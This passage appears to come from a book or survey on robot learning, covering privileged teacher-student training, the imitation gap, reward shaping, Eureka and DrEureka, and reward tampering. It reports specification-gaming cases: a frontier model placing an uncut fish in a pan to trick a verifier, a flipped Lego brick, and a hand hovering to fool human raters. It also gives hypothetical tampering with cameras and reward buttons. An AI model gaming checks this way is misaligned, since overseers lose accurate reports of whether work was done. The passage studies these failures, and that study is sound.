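$$\hat{\ell}_t = \phi(x_{t-k:t-1},\, a_{t-k:t-1}).$$

3. The simulated robot walks using these estimates, which are useless at first. The program stores each stretch of movement together with the correct list.
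4. The adaptation module trains to reduce $\|\hat{\ell}_t - \ell_t\|^2$, and the simulated robot walks again with the improved estimates.
5. The real robot runs the base policy and the adaptation module, without the encoder.

The module doesn't estimate friction or load directly. A robot with a heavy load and a robot with weak motors may both need to push harder, and the policy doesn't have to know which is the case. The poor early estimates also help, because they lead the simulated robot into awkward movements like those it may make in reality. *RMA* warns that a module trained only on walks with the correct list would not handle such deviations. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) used the same procedure for a two-legged robot, with 70 steps of history, or about two seconds.

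Before the robot's first step, its history contains no evidence about the floor. If half the simulated floors are ice and half are concrete, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the two lists, which may suit neither floor. This rarely matters for long, because every step gives the robot evidence about the floor.

Inferring hidden conditions from recent movement is now standard in the field. *Physical AI*, for example, covers it in the chapter on whole-body control, alongside methods that explicitly estimate velocity, contact and terrain.

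### The mug in one of two drawers

Suppose a mug is in one of two closed drawers, and the robot may open only one. A gap above each drawer lets the robot see inside if it raises its camera first. The teacher receives the mug's location from the simulator's state, so it opens the correct drawer at once without raising the camera.

The student gets the same image of two closed drawers in every attempt. The teacher's answer is "left" in half of the attempts and "right" in the other half. If the student opens the left drawer with probability $p$, its average error under the usual loss for imitating choices is

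$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A perfectly trained student therefore finds the mug half the time, although a student that looked first would find it every time. More training data doesn't help, because the teacher never demonstrates looking. Letting the student take control doesn't help either, as the teacher would still name the right drawer in every situation.

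Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the copy that the student learns the imitation gap. They prove that if the student can learn any policy that depends only on its observations, the best copy is an average:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\;\big|\;\mathcal{O}(s) = z\big].$$

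Here $z$ is everything the student has observed so far. For each $z$, the student averages the teacher's behavior over all the states that would have looked the same. If the student copies arm positions instead of choosing between drawers, the average can be worse than a guess. If one handle is 20 cm to the left and the other is 20 cm to the right, the student minimizes squared error by reaching for the middle, where there is no handle.

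A critic that receives only the state can have a related problem. Suppose the robot raises its camera, looks, and lowers it again before opening a drawer. The mug, the drawers and the arm are where they were before, so the critic's estimate is unchanged, even though the robot's chance of success has risen from 50% to 100% because it now remembers where the mug is. The critic therefore gives looking no credit, and the discount makes looking seem slightly harmful because it delays the reward. To value looking correctly, the critic would need the robot's past observations as well as the state.

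*RAIL* (2026) gives a condition under which the imitation gap is zero. Given what the student has observed, the teacher's extra information must not help predict the teacher's action. ANYmal comes close to meeting this condition. After a foot hits a step, the joint readings show the step, and both teacher and student lift the foot. Just before the impact, only the teacher has the information needed to lift it, but the student's mistake causes a stumble rather than failure of the whole task. Privileged training seems to work so well for walking because walking itself produces the missing information. A robot in front of two closed drawers has to take extra actions to get it.

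Yin and colleagues' peg-inserting policy performed worse in the simulator when camera images replaced exact state. The imitation gap may also explain part of this drop, but images that show the peg too coarsely could have caused the same drop, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

### Closing the imitation gap

One remedy is to let the student learn from its own reward as well as from the teacher. Weihs and colleagues combine the two losses with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation:

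$$\mathcal{L} = w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}.$$

The weight $w$ comes from an auxiliary network trained only to copy the teacher from the student's observations. In front of the closed drawers, this network spreads its probability over several actions while the teacher puts nearly all of its probability on one, so $w$ is small and the student learns mainly by trial and error. Eventually the student raises its camera by chance and earns more reward. Once the student has looked, the auxiliary network can predict the teacher's choice, so $w$ rises and the student copies the teacher again.

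Training by imitation first and by reward afterwards would be simpler and would probably work for the drawers, but Weihs and colleagues show how it can fail with an example of four doors. The first door gives 1 point but needs a code. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and only the teacher knows which is which. A student that imitates the teacher picks one of these three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, while entering the code would earn 1 point every time. Later training by reward has to undo this habit and then find the code by guessing, and a random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Their method did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two across 13 tasks, but all the tasks were simulated.

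Engineers can also limit what the teacher sees. If the teacher isn't given the mug's location, it has to look for the mug, and the student can copy that search. Weihs and colleagues found in a simple grid world that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. But a teacher with exactly the student's view gets no extra information from the simulator, so it is as hard to train as the student would have been without a teacher. A sensible compromise is to give the teacher information the student can soon sense for itself, such as friction, and withhold what the student would have to look for.

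Newer methods let the teacher keep its extra information but train it to behave in ways the student can copy. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) tests this in a grid world where the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route requires no turning, but a student that copied it would walk into obstacles it couldn't see, so the teacher has to turn as it moves, even though it can see the obstacles without turning. *RAIL*, which also aims to produce teachers that students can copy, converts both agents' observations into a common internal format and reports a small imitation gap where earlier methods left a large one.

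Both kinds of remedy usually need a reward, which is easy to get in a simulator but not always elsewhere. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses demonstrations and a prior assumption about the penalty for exploring in certain key states. The robot weighs that penalty against what it could learn by exploring. In the drawer example, a person would still have to identify looking through the gap as a key state beforehand.

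### Frontier models that practise with the simulator's state

All these methods train the student by changing its network's weights. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, asked whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can benefit from privileged information without changing their weights. They had AI agents write 25 simulations of physical work, such as welding, folding towels and filleting fish. The resulting set of tasks, RoboWorld, is unrelated to *RobotWorld*.

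A model with restricted access gets camera images and readings from the robot. A model with privileged access can also read the simulator's state. With restricted access, none of the three tested models completed any of the 25 test tasks. On 25 easier tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 32%. Humanoid tasks were especially hard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra scored zero on all three, and Opus 5.5 completed only one, by kicking a football into the goal while its robot fell over.

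For the learning experiments, Opus 5.5 made three attempts of up to three hours each at tasks from 11 simulations. The simulator reset to the same starting state for each attempt, but the model kept its notes and code. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

| Access to the simulator's state | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| During every attempt | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Only during earlier practice | 0.17 | 0.29 |

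The last row is the closest to what a real robot would need. The model had already succeeded with privileged access, then had to manage without it on altered versions of the scene. At first it did hardly better than a model with no such practice, perhaps because it had come to rely on numbers it no longer had. In football, for instance, it earned nothing on its first attempt without this access and full reward on the next two. By the third attempt it was clearly ahead of the other model, but it had also practised for longer in total, so the privileged state information may account for only part of the lead.

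Aggarwal and Welleck also tried coaching. A model attempted the task with privileged access, and a copy of it then coached a new model with restricted access. The student could ask for up to ten hints. Before answering, the coach read the state of the student's simulation, but it could give only advice in words, without positions or robot commands. Coached students averaged 0.29 on their first attempt, closing three quarters of the gap between 0.14 and 0.34. One student, GPT-6 Astra, had tried for more than four and a half hours to hold a towel with both grippers. The coach suggested folding it in stages with one gripper, so that the table supported most of the cloth, and the student succeeded about 40 minutes later.

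Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that a model with privileged state can teach one that gets only the observations a real robot would get. This holds for the advice about the towel, which would be just as good in a real laundry. But the coach was still using the simulator's state while it gave hints, which a real laundry doesn't have. A fairer test would remove the coach and measure how much the student had retained.

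Aggarwal and Welleck's last experiment removes the privileged information completely. A frontier model wrote programs that used the simulator's state to solve two tasks with a gift box, either removing its lid or opening it and moving a particular block to a tray. The programs succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 starting arrangements. Aggarwal and Welleck then used 1,000 of the successful runs to train $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions). The model received only images from three cameras and the robot's own readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, and it reached 55% on arrangements unlike those in its training.

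This matches the success rate of Opus 5.5 controlling the robot step by step, and $\pi_{0.5}$ took about two minutes per task instead of 29. Its success rate is still far below the 96.7% of the programs it learned from. The drawer problem is probably not the main reason for this gap, since the robot has to take off the lid before it can reach the block, and the cameras can then see inside. Nobody has yet tried the trained policy on a real robot, which Aggarwal and Welleck describe as possible only "in principle".

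The simulator's state also helped prevent undeserved rewards. In the filleting task, the robot has to cut the fillets off a fish and put the frame, the skeleton that remains, into a separate pan. Opus 5.5 guessed that the verifier, the code that scores the attempt, would check only the frame's location, so it tried to get partial credit by putting the whole uncut fish, with the frame still inside, into the pan. The verifier found fillet meat in the pan and gave no reward.

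## Writing a goal in code

Opus 5.5's trick with the uncut fish would have worked if the verifier had checked only the frame's position. Code can check only what somebody thought to check, and a task can usually go wrong in more ways than anyone anticipates.

The person's goal, the success test and the reward function are different things, and each can be wrong in its own way. The goal is what the person wants, for example a mug on the shelf, ready for tomorrow's coffee, in an otherwise unchanged kitchen. Nobody writes all of this down, so the success test only approximates the goal. The reward function is useful only if a policy trained on it passes the test. If the reward grows as the mug gets closer to the shelf, a policy may learn to hold the mug just above the shelf forever, and it would fail every time even if the success test were perfect.

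### Five versions of a test for the mug

Suppose a programmer writes the success test for the mug in a simulator and adds a condition each time something slips through.

1. The mug is higher than the shelf board. The code reads one number, the mug's height. The test passes while the gripper still holds the mug in the air, even on the other side of the room.
2. The mug is also within 15 cm of the middle of the shelf, and the gripper isn't touching it. The code now reads the full positions of mug and shelf, and the simulator's list of which bodies are in contact. The test passes with the mug lying on its side.
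3. The mug's axis is also within 10 degrees of vertical, so the code reads its orientation. The test passes after the arm has swept two other cups onto the floor.
4. Every other cup is also within 2 cm of where it started. The code reads the position of each cup now and at the beginning. The test passes while the mug is still rocking on the edge of the board.
5. The mug has also touched the board and moved slower than 1 cm/s for a full second. The code reads contacts and speeds over time. The test passes with a chipped mug.

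The chip is a problem even in the simulator. If the simulator models the mug as a rigid body, it has no variable for damage. The programmer could limit the contact force instead, but would have to guess how much force the mug can withstand.

Each repair takes the programmer only a line or two, because the simulator already stores the variable. In a real kitchen, the robot has to estimate each variable from sensor data. The mug may hide the cups behind it, the gripper may hide the mug, and no camera shows directly whether two surfaces touch. Extra conditions can then introduce errors as well as prevent them. If the robot judges each of the five conditions correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it rejects about one in seven properly placed mugs ($1 - 0.97^5$).

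*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, concludes that tests of this kind are confined to simulation because they need exact object poses. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since Telrandhe and Sharma's cube detector was a hand-written rule and ran on a real arm. But the rule needed three corrections with only one cube and one tray, which suggests that writing one for a kitchen would take a lot of work.

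Even in simulation, a wrong test can badly distort results, because the programmer writes it once and it then determines every score on that task. It may also change which of two policies ranks higher. Wan and colleagues note that benchmark papers report the policies' success rates, but much less often report how frequently the test itself is wrong.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward function is the success test itself, which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. This is called a sparse reward. Nobody has to write a second piece of code that might conflict with the test, but an untrained robot learns almost nothing from the reward. If random movements put the mug on the shelf once in 10,000 attempts, the algorithm receives 9,999 zeros for every 1. At 48 seconds per attempt, the longest that Telrandhe and Sharma's arm took, that one success would take about five and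 a half days.

Sparse rewards work much better if the policy already succeeds occasionally. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, which trains a vision-language-action model with the simulator's success check as its only reward. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, it reached nearly perfect scores. So the case for elaborate rewards is weaker than it was when every policy started from random movements, at least for tasks that someone can demonstrate.

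A shaped reward adds partial credit along the way. Suppose the arm gets 1 point for placing the mug and 0.1 points for every step in which it holds the mug. With a discount of 0.99, holding the mug forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points, so the best policy never puts it down. In a well-known case from a boat-racing game, designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this case to warn that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based".

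The term comes from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher where the robot has made more progress. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Let the potential $\Phi$ be 1 minus the mug's distance, in metres, from its place on the shelf. Moving the mug from 50 cm away to 40 cm away raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6 and gives a reward of $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.094$. Moving it back gives $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.105$, so the robot loses a little reward each time it moves the mug back and forth.

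The guarantee follows from adding up the extra rewards over $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is bounded and the task has no fixed end, the term with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, leaving a total bonus of $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the robot started, so every policy gets the same total bonus, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it, whatever potential the designer chose. If attempts do end, the potential has to count as zero at the end. Otherwise, a policy that runs out of time with the mug near the shelf keeps a bonus that should have been cancelled.

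The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. If the potential doesn't account for an obstacle, it can keep leading the arm into a dead end for a long time. Shaping also preserves mistakes in the original reward, so if that reward counts a mug on its side as a success, the shaped version does too. Many robot rewards don't have this form. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training humanoids, describes practical rewards for walking as weighted sums of heuristic terms, such as a bonus for speed and a penalty for jerky movement. The theorem doesn't cover such sums in general, and their weights determine what the robot does.

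### Rules about the whole movement

A test on the final state can't detect whether the arm tipped the mug upside down on the way. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and timing, such as "the tilt always stays below 20 degrees" or "the mug eventually stands on the shelf". A program can check a recorded movement against such a rule. In a variant called signal temporal logic, the check returns a number called the satisfaction margin, which is positive if the movement obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it.

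Wan and colleagues use the rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table. If it closes at distance $d$, the margin is

$$\rho = 0.25 - d.$$

Closing at 0.10 m gives a margin of 0.15 m, and closing at 0.30 m gives −0.05 m. For a rule with "always", the margin is the smallest value over the whole movement. If the mug tilts by 5, 12 and then 17 degrees, its margins under the 20-degree rule are 15, 8 and 3 degrees, so the margin for the whole movement is 3 degrees. For a rule with "eventually", the margin is the largest value.

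Because the margin changes gradually, it can serve as a shaped reward. TGPO, one of the systems in the survey, splits a formula into subgoals and standing constraints and builds a reward in stages from them. But the margin adds a preference that the rule didn't contain. Closing the gripper 0.05 m from the table scores better than closing it at 0.20 m, although both obey the rule and the person may not care which happens. When two rules are combined, the margin for "A and B" is the smaller of their margins, so if one is in degrees and the other in metres, somebody has to decide how many degrees count as much as a centimetre.

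Margins can also give early warnings. A model predicts the rest of the movement, and a statistical method called conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to put a range around the predicted margin. If the predicted margin is 3 degrees and 95% of past errors were below 5 degrees, the true margin could be as low as −2, so the system warns before the coffee spills. The 95% figure holds only if new movements resemble those used to measure the errors. Training a policy to score well on the same check breaks this condition because the training changes the movements.

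Temporal logic makes a rule precise, but checking the rule still requires values for its variables. SafeManip, which checks simulated movements against safety rules, reads those values directly from the simulator's state and leaves the perception needed on real hardware for future work.

### The arm that flipped the brick

The classic case of a badly written robot reward is a simulated Lego-stacking task from 2017 by Popov and colleagues. The arm was supposed to put a red brick on top of a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward measured the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised its bottom face and was easier than lifting the brick and placing it precisely.

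The reward probably looked sensible because the intended result satisfied it. A red brick stacked on a blue brick of the same size has its bottom face one brick's height above the table, but a red brick lying upside down on the table has its bottom face at about the same height. Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions that a fuller specification would add: the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Like the repairs to the mug test, both conditions use more of the simulator's state.

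Better learning algorithms don't solve this, and may make it worse. A poor algorithm might never discover that flipping earns reward. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Pan and colleagues later found that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behavior as capability grows. A reward that has worked with several weaker policies may therefore fail with a stronger one. *Beyond Reward Hacking* also looks for similar failures outside the reward, for example in the rules that decide when a humanoid moves on to harder terrain.

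There is less evidence of robots gaming their goals than the well-known brick example suggests. Wan and colleagues write that researchers have so far shown systematic gaming of final-state checks in language models solving reasoning puzzles, but not in robot policies. The fish in the pan comes close, but the check caught it. Rewards that score the whole movement have led to at least one clear failure on real hardware, in which a four-legged robot could not take a step.

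### A reward as evidence about the goal

Suppose a programmer has written a reward that works in every training world. The robot could treat that reward as a definitive statement of what people want, or only as evidence of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for treating it as evidence.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward in worlds made of dirt and grass, and it works. Then the robot goes somewhere with lava, which the reward doesn't penalize because she never thought of it. A robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through the lava.

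The reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ records how much of each thing a route contains, such as metres of grass or metres of lava, and $w$ holds the points for each. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that match what she wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the training worlds. The method assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in those worlds:

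$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big).$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average content of the routes that a robot takes in the training worlds if it follows $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ expresses how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\,P(w^*).$$

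The designer's reward is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass. But no training route contains lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever weights she writes, and her reward is equally consistent with a true lava weight of 0, −100 or +100.

If the three lava weights are equally probable, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, just like a robot that takes the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot prefer routes that do well even under the worst plausible weights. If the detour over dirt loses 4 points and the lava might lose 100, the robot takes the detour. In tests in small grid worlds, robots that planned this way entered lava far less often than robots that took the reward literally.

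This addresses a weakness that fixing the mug test can't remove. Someone might train the arm on a thousand simulated shelves without ever putting a sleeping cat on one. But the method needs a separate entry in $\phi$ for the new thing, so the robot has to notice that a cat isn't an unusual cup. The method can also make a robot useless. If the training worlds had no doormats, just as they had no lava, a robot that assumes the worst about everything new may refuse to cross one. Asking a person would often be better than taking a detour, as long as the robot doesn't ask too often.

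### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal. Its method leaves this work to a language model, in this case GPT-4.

1. The model receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and the actions.
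2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
3. The program trains a policy in simulation with each reward function that runs.
4. A task metric, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function $F$, scores each policy.
5. The model receives the best reward function together with a record of how $F$ and each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

One search repeats this five times, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, so a task could involve up to 400 reward functions. The record in the last step matters because a score alone doesn't show what went wrong. For example, if the penalty for spinning too fast hardly changed during training, the model can raise its weight or rewrite it. Without this record, average scores on one of the two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%.

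Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which involved ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since their detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. The experts presumably tried far fewer than 400 versions, but they had the advantage that the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. With training in stages, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen using a reward that Eureka produced.

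Eureka's rewards often had little in common with the human ones. When it started from human rewards, it improved even poor ones, so Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This seems plausible, since it is easy to see that a mug's tilt matters but hard to know whether ten degrees of tilt should be penalized as much as five centimetres of distance.

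But the search depends on $F$, and $F$ came with the benchmark. For 20 of the tasks, it was an existing yes-or-no success test computed from the simulator's state. Eureka turns a success test into a reward that is easier to learn from, but a person still has to turn the goal into a success test. For the mug, Eureka could start only after the programmer had finished all five versions of the test. If the programmer had supplied the fourth version by mistake, Eureka would have searched for rewards that helped the robot pass that test, even if it left mugs rocking on the edge.

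Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want, and that for open-ended tasks it may not exist. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting gait was somewhat slower than the one Eureka had optimised for the metric, but it was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

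### DrEureka and a robot that would not walk

A reward that does well in simulation can fail on a real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used Eureka to write a reward for training the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to walk forward at 2 m/s. On the real robot, the resulting policy moved at 0.0 m/s.

DrEureka explains that a simulated robot often scores higher if it overstrains its motors or moves unnaturally, so the search tends to discard rewards that penalise such behaviour. It therefore instructs the language model to include terms for safety, stability and smoothness from the start, so that the model can balance them against speed. A fixed penalty added afterwards could easily be too weak, or so strong that the robot hardly moves.

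DrEureka also chooses the ranges for domain randomization. It takes the policy trained with the new reward, changes one physical parameter at a time and records the values at which the policy still works. The language model receives these limits, picks which parameters to vary and usually narrows their ranges. It proposes 16 sets of ranges, and DrEureka trains a separate policy on each. Ma and colleagues tested these policies on a 5-metre track.

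| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, best set | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Both policies were trained without randomized physics, so the safety instruction, a few sentences of English, must account for most of the increase from 0.0 to 1.21 m/s, which is almost as fast as the human-designed version. The average of the 16 sets is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best set, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best one only by trying all 16 on the real robot. Without the measured limits, the model chose ranges that made 15 of the 16 policies move so violently that they often triggered the motors' protective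 cut-off.

When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

Ma and colleagues also made the Go1 walk on a yoga ball, a task with no human design to copy. It stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a strap for support, and for over four minutes in an outdoor run. This is a good result for rewards and ranges that no engineer had tuned, because the simulator could not model how the ball deforms. But DrEureka's search still ranks rewards by a metric $F$ computed in simulation. DrEureka automates much of what comes after the success test, but a person still has to supply the test.

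### Who writes the metric now?

More recent work has begun to automate the metric too. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object that Eureka "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is". Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a written description of the robot and the task. Language models write the reward functions, then devise metrics from the same description and use them to rank the trained policies. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They also found that the average candidate fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

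This saves a person work but also removes a check. If the model interprets "put the mug on the shelf" as a requirement about height, the same mistake can enter both the reward and the metric, and the ranking will then look excellent. With Eureka, a person's test would have exposed the mistake.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a Eureka-style search with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as a baseline for its own method. The model builds the simulated task and its evaluator, then compares the candidates itself. The search is limited to two rounds of two candidates to match the training given to the other methods in the comparison. Each candidate requires training a policy from scratch in 4,096 parallel simulations. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists the need for such full training runs as a drawback of Eureka and of a newer system,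 the Reward Design Agent.

The Reward Design Agent lets a model look at the trained behavior as well as the training numbers. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), it scored 0.70 for following instructions on a set of humanoid tasks, while a Eureka baseline that used only numbers scored 0.47. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the scores, so part of the improvement may be agreement between models about what good behavior looks like.

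Other successors reduce the amount of reward code that has to be right at once. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, each with a simpler reward. For the mug, these might be reaching, gripping, lifting and placing. *MAPL* (2026), a method for legged robots, says that generated reward code still needs substantial manual tuning, partly because language models are poor at judging the size of numerical rewards. MAPL instead asks the language model which of two movements is better, trains a scoring model on the answers, and rewards the robot for changes in the score. Eurekaverse has the language model write the training terrain. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, reports that the parkour skills learned on this terrain transferred to a real robot.

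On real robots, people still help build the test before the automation starts. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes ENPIRE, in which coding agents examine real attempts and rewrite the training code. Before the agents begin, the system uses human feedback to construct ways to reset the scene, verify success and keep the robot safe. This order is sensible, and it puts human effort into work that Eureka assumed was already done.

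### Counting grains of sand

Every test and reward so far has read variables from a simulator. A sufficiently capable robot would have something similar in its world model, the internal model of its surroundings that it uses to predict what its actions will do. If that model contains a variable for the mug, perhaps a programmer could write the goal in terms of that variable and use the robot in a real kitchen.

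People have debated this idea on an AI safety forum, under the post *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function assigns a value to every outcome. The post quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that an AI could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and that such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The post questions whether it would be easy, because reinforcement learning selects agents that earn reward, and those agents may end up pursuing something that only coincided with reward in training.

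One commenter adds that today's agents can't have a goal like counting sand unless somebody specifies a measurement, such as a sensor reading or a property of a simulation. A goal about real sand would need a way to translate the words into the agent's terms. But the same method could also translate "count the sand without causing harm", so simple goals might not be much easier to specify than complicated ones.

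The user tailcalled disagrees and expects programmers to write goals in code, using variables in the world model that engineers have designed to represent the right things. If the world model were a hand-written physics simulation, it would already contain a data structure with the number of grains of sand. The agent would use the model to predict the consequences of its actions, calculate their utility from that number and choose the best action. In practice, the agent would learn most of its model, but tailcalled thinks engineers could still make sure it contains a few chosen variables without having to understand the rest. This should get easier as models improve, though it would work better for goals about sand than for goals about goodness.

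The main objection is that engineers may not be able to find the sand in a learned model. They could look for something that behaves like the sand in a physics simulation, but if their assumptions about real sand are wrong, they may pick the wrong variable or none. tailcalled suggests building the model so that the laws of physics take the same form at every place and time. Engineers could then look up what the model contains at a particular spot on the beach. He concedes that simulating the world in such detail is computationally hopeless, that nobody has tried the approach, and that the result can only be as good as its assumptions.

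The blog post *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) takes the opposite view for nearly all goals that people would care about. It argues that once the goal and the surroundings are complex enough, writing a function that assigns a value to any state of the world is extremely difficult or impossible. An agent would have to learn that function from data, as it learns everything else.

Robots already use a modest version of tailcalled's proposal, and it works better than the objections suggest. The modular system of Gervet and colleagues built a map with cells labelled "couch", and its programmers wrote the goal in terms of that map. The system succeeded in 90% of attempts in real homes. But a couch is large and has a familiar name, and the robot only had to stop near it. The five versions of the mug test need variables for contact, tilt and the positions of every cup, all accurate to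 within centimetres or a few degrees. The proposal looks most promising for goals that depend on a few coarse variables, and much less promising for a goal like tidying a kitchen.

Defining the goal in terms of the robot's own model may also let the robot tamper with it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world may be able to affect its own task specification, which an agent in a sealed-off simulator can't do. If the goal is that the variable for the mug reads "on the shelf", the robot can satisfy it by moving the mug or by making the variable wrong. Suppose its tracking software keeps the last known position whenever something blocks the camera. The arm could hold the mug against the shelf, cover the lens and let go. The mug would fall and break, but the variable would still read "on the shelf", so the goal would count as achieved.

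## Judging success from what a robot can sense

Covering the lens works because the goal refers to the robot's record of the mug. A thought experiment from AI alignment research raises the same problem without any internal model. Someone wants a robot to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and rewards the robot by pressing a button whenever they see an apricot on it. As long as the person presses the button only for real apricots, a robot that learns to get the button pressed also learns to put apricots on the plate.

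The two come apart once the robot has another way to get the reward. It could put a plastic apricot on the plate, hold up a photograph of one, or press the button itself. The general argument has six premises:

1. The person wants something to be true of the world.
2. The reward depends on a report about the world, from a camera, a program or a person.
3. The report can be good when the goal has not been met.
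4. The robot is able to cause such a report.
5. Training discovers how to do this and makes it more frequent.
6. Any further check is another report, which the robot could also learn to influence.

If the first five hold, training can produce a robot that gets good reports without reaching the goal. If the sixth also holds, extra checks never solve the problem permanently.

The first three premises hold for any robot that learns in a real room, whatever its abilities, where sensors can't distinguish every good outcome from every bad one. How much skill the fourth and fifth require depends on the trick. Blocking a camera or picking up the wrong object takes no more skill than the task itself, but making a convincing fake apricot does. Only the sixth premise requires a very capable agent. An arm bolted to a table can't unplug a camera on the far wall, so a second camera there may be enough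 to stop the trick.

A robot can learn to tamper with its reward without planning to. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot that can do this by holding a button in one region of its workspace. Random movements are very unlikely to lead to a policy that tampers, but TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently learned to do it if the robot's target lay in that region during one of the episodes. The researchers had built the loophole in, so the experiment doesn't show how common loopholes are, only that an ordinary algorithm will exploit one it comes across.

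Engineers could penalise tampering during training, or try to give the robot a goal about the apricot itself. If somebody else swapped the apricot for a plastic one, a robot with a goal about the apricot would fetch a real one, while a robot that had only learned not to tamper would have no reason to react. A finished robot that follows written instructions doesn't need to be rewarded, but its habits still come from the rewards it received in training.

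### The hand in front of the ball

Krakovna and colleagues describe an example from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. People compared clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on the model's scores. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

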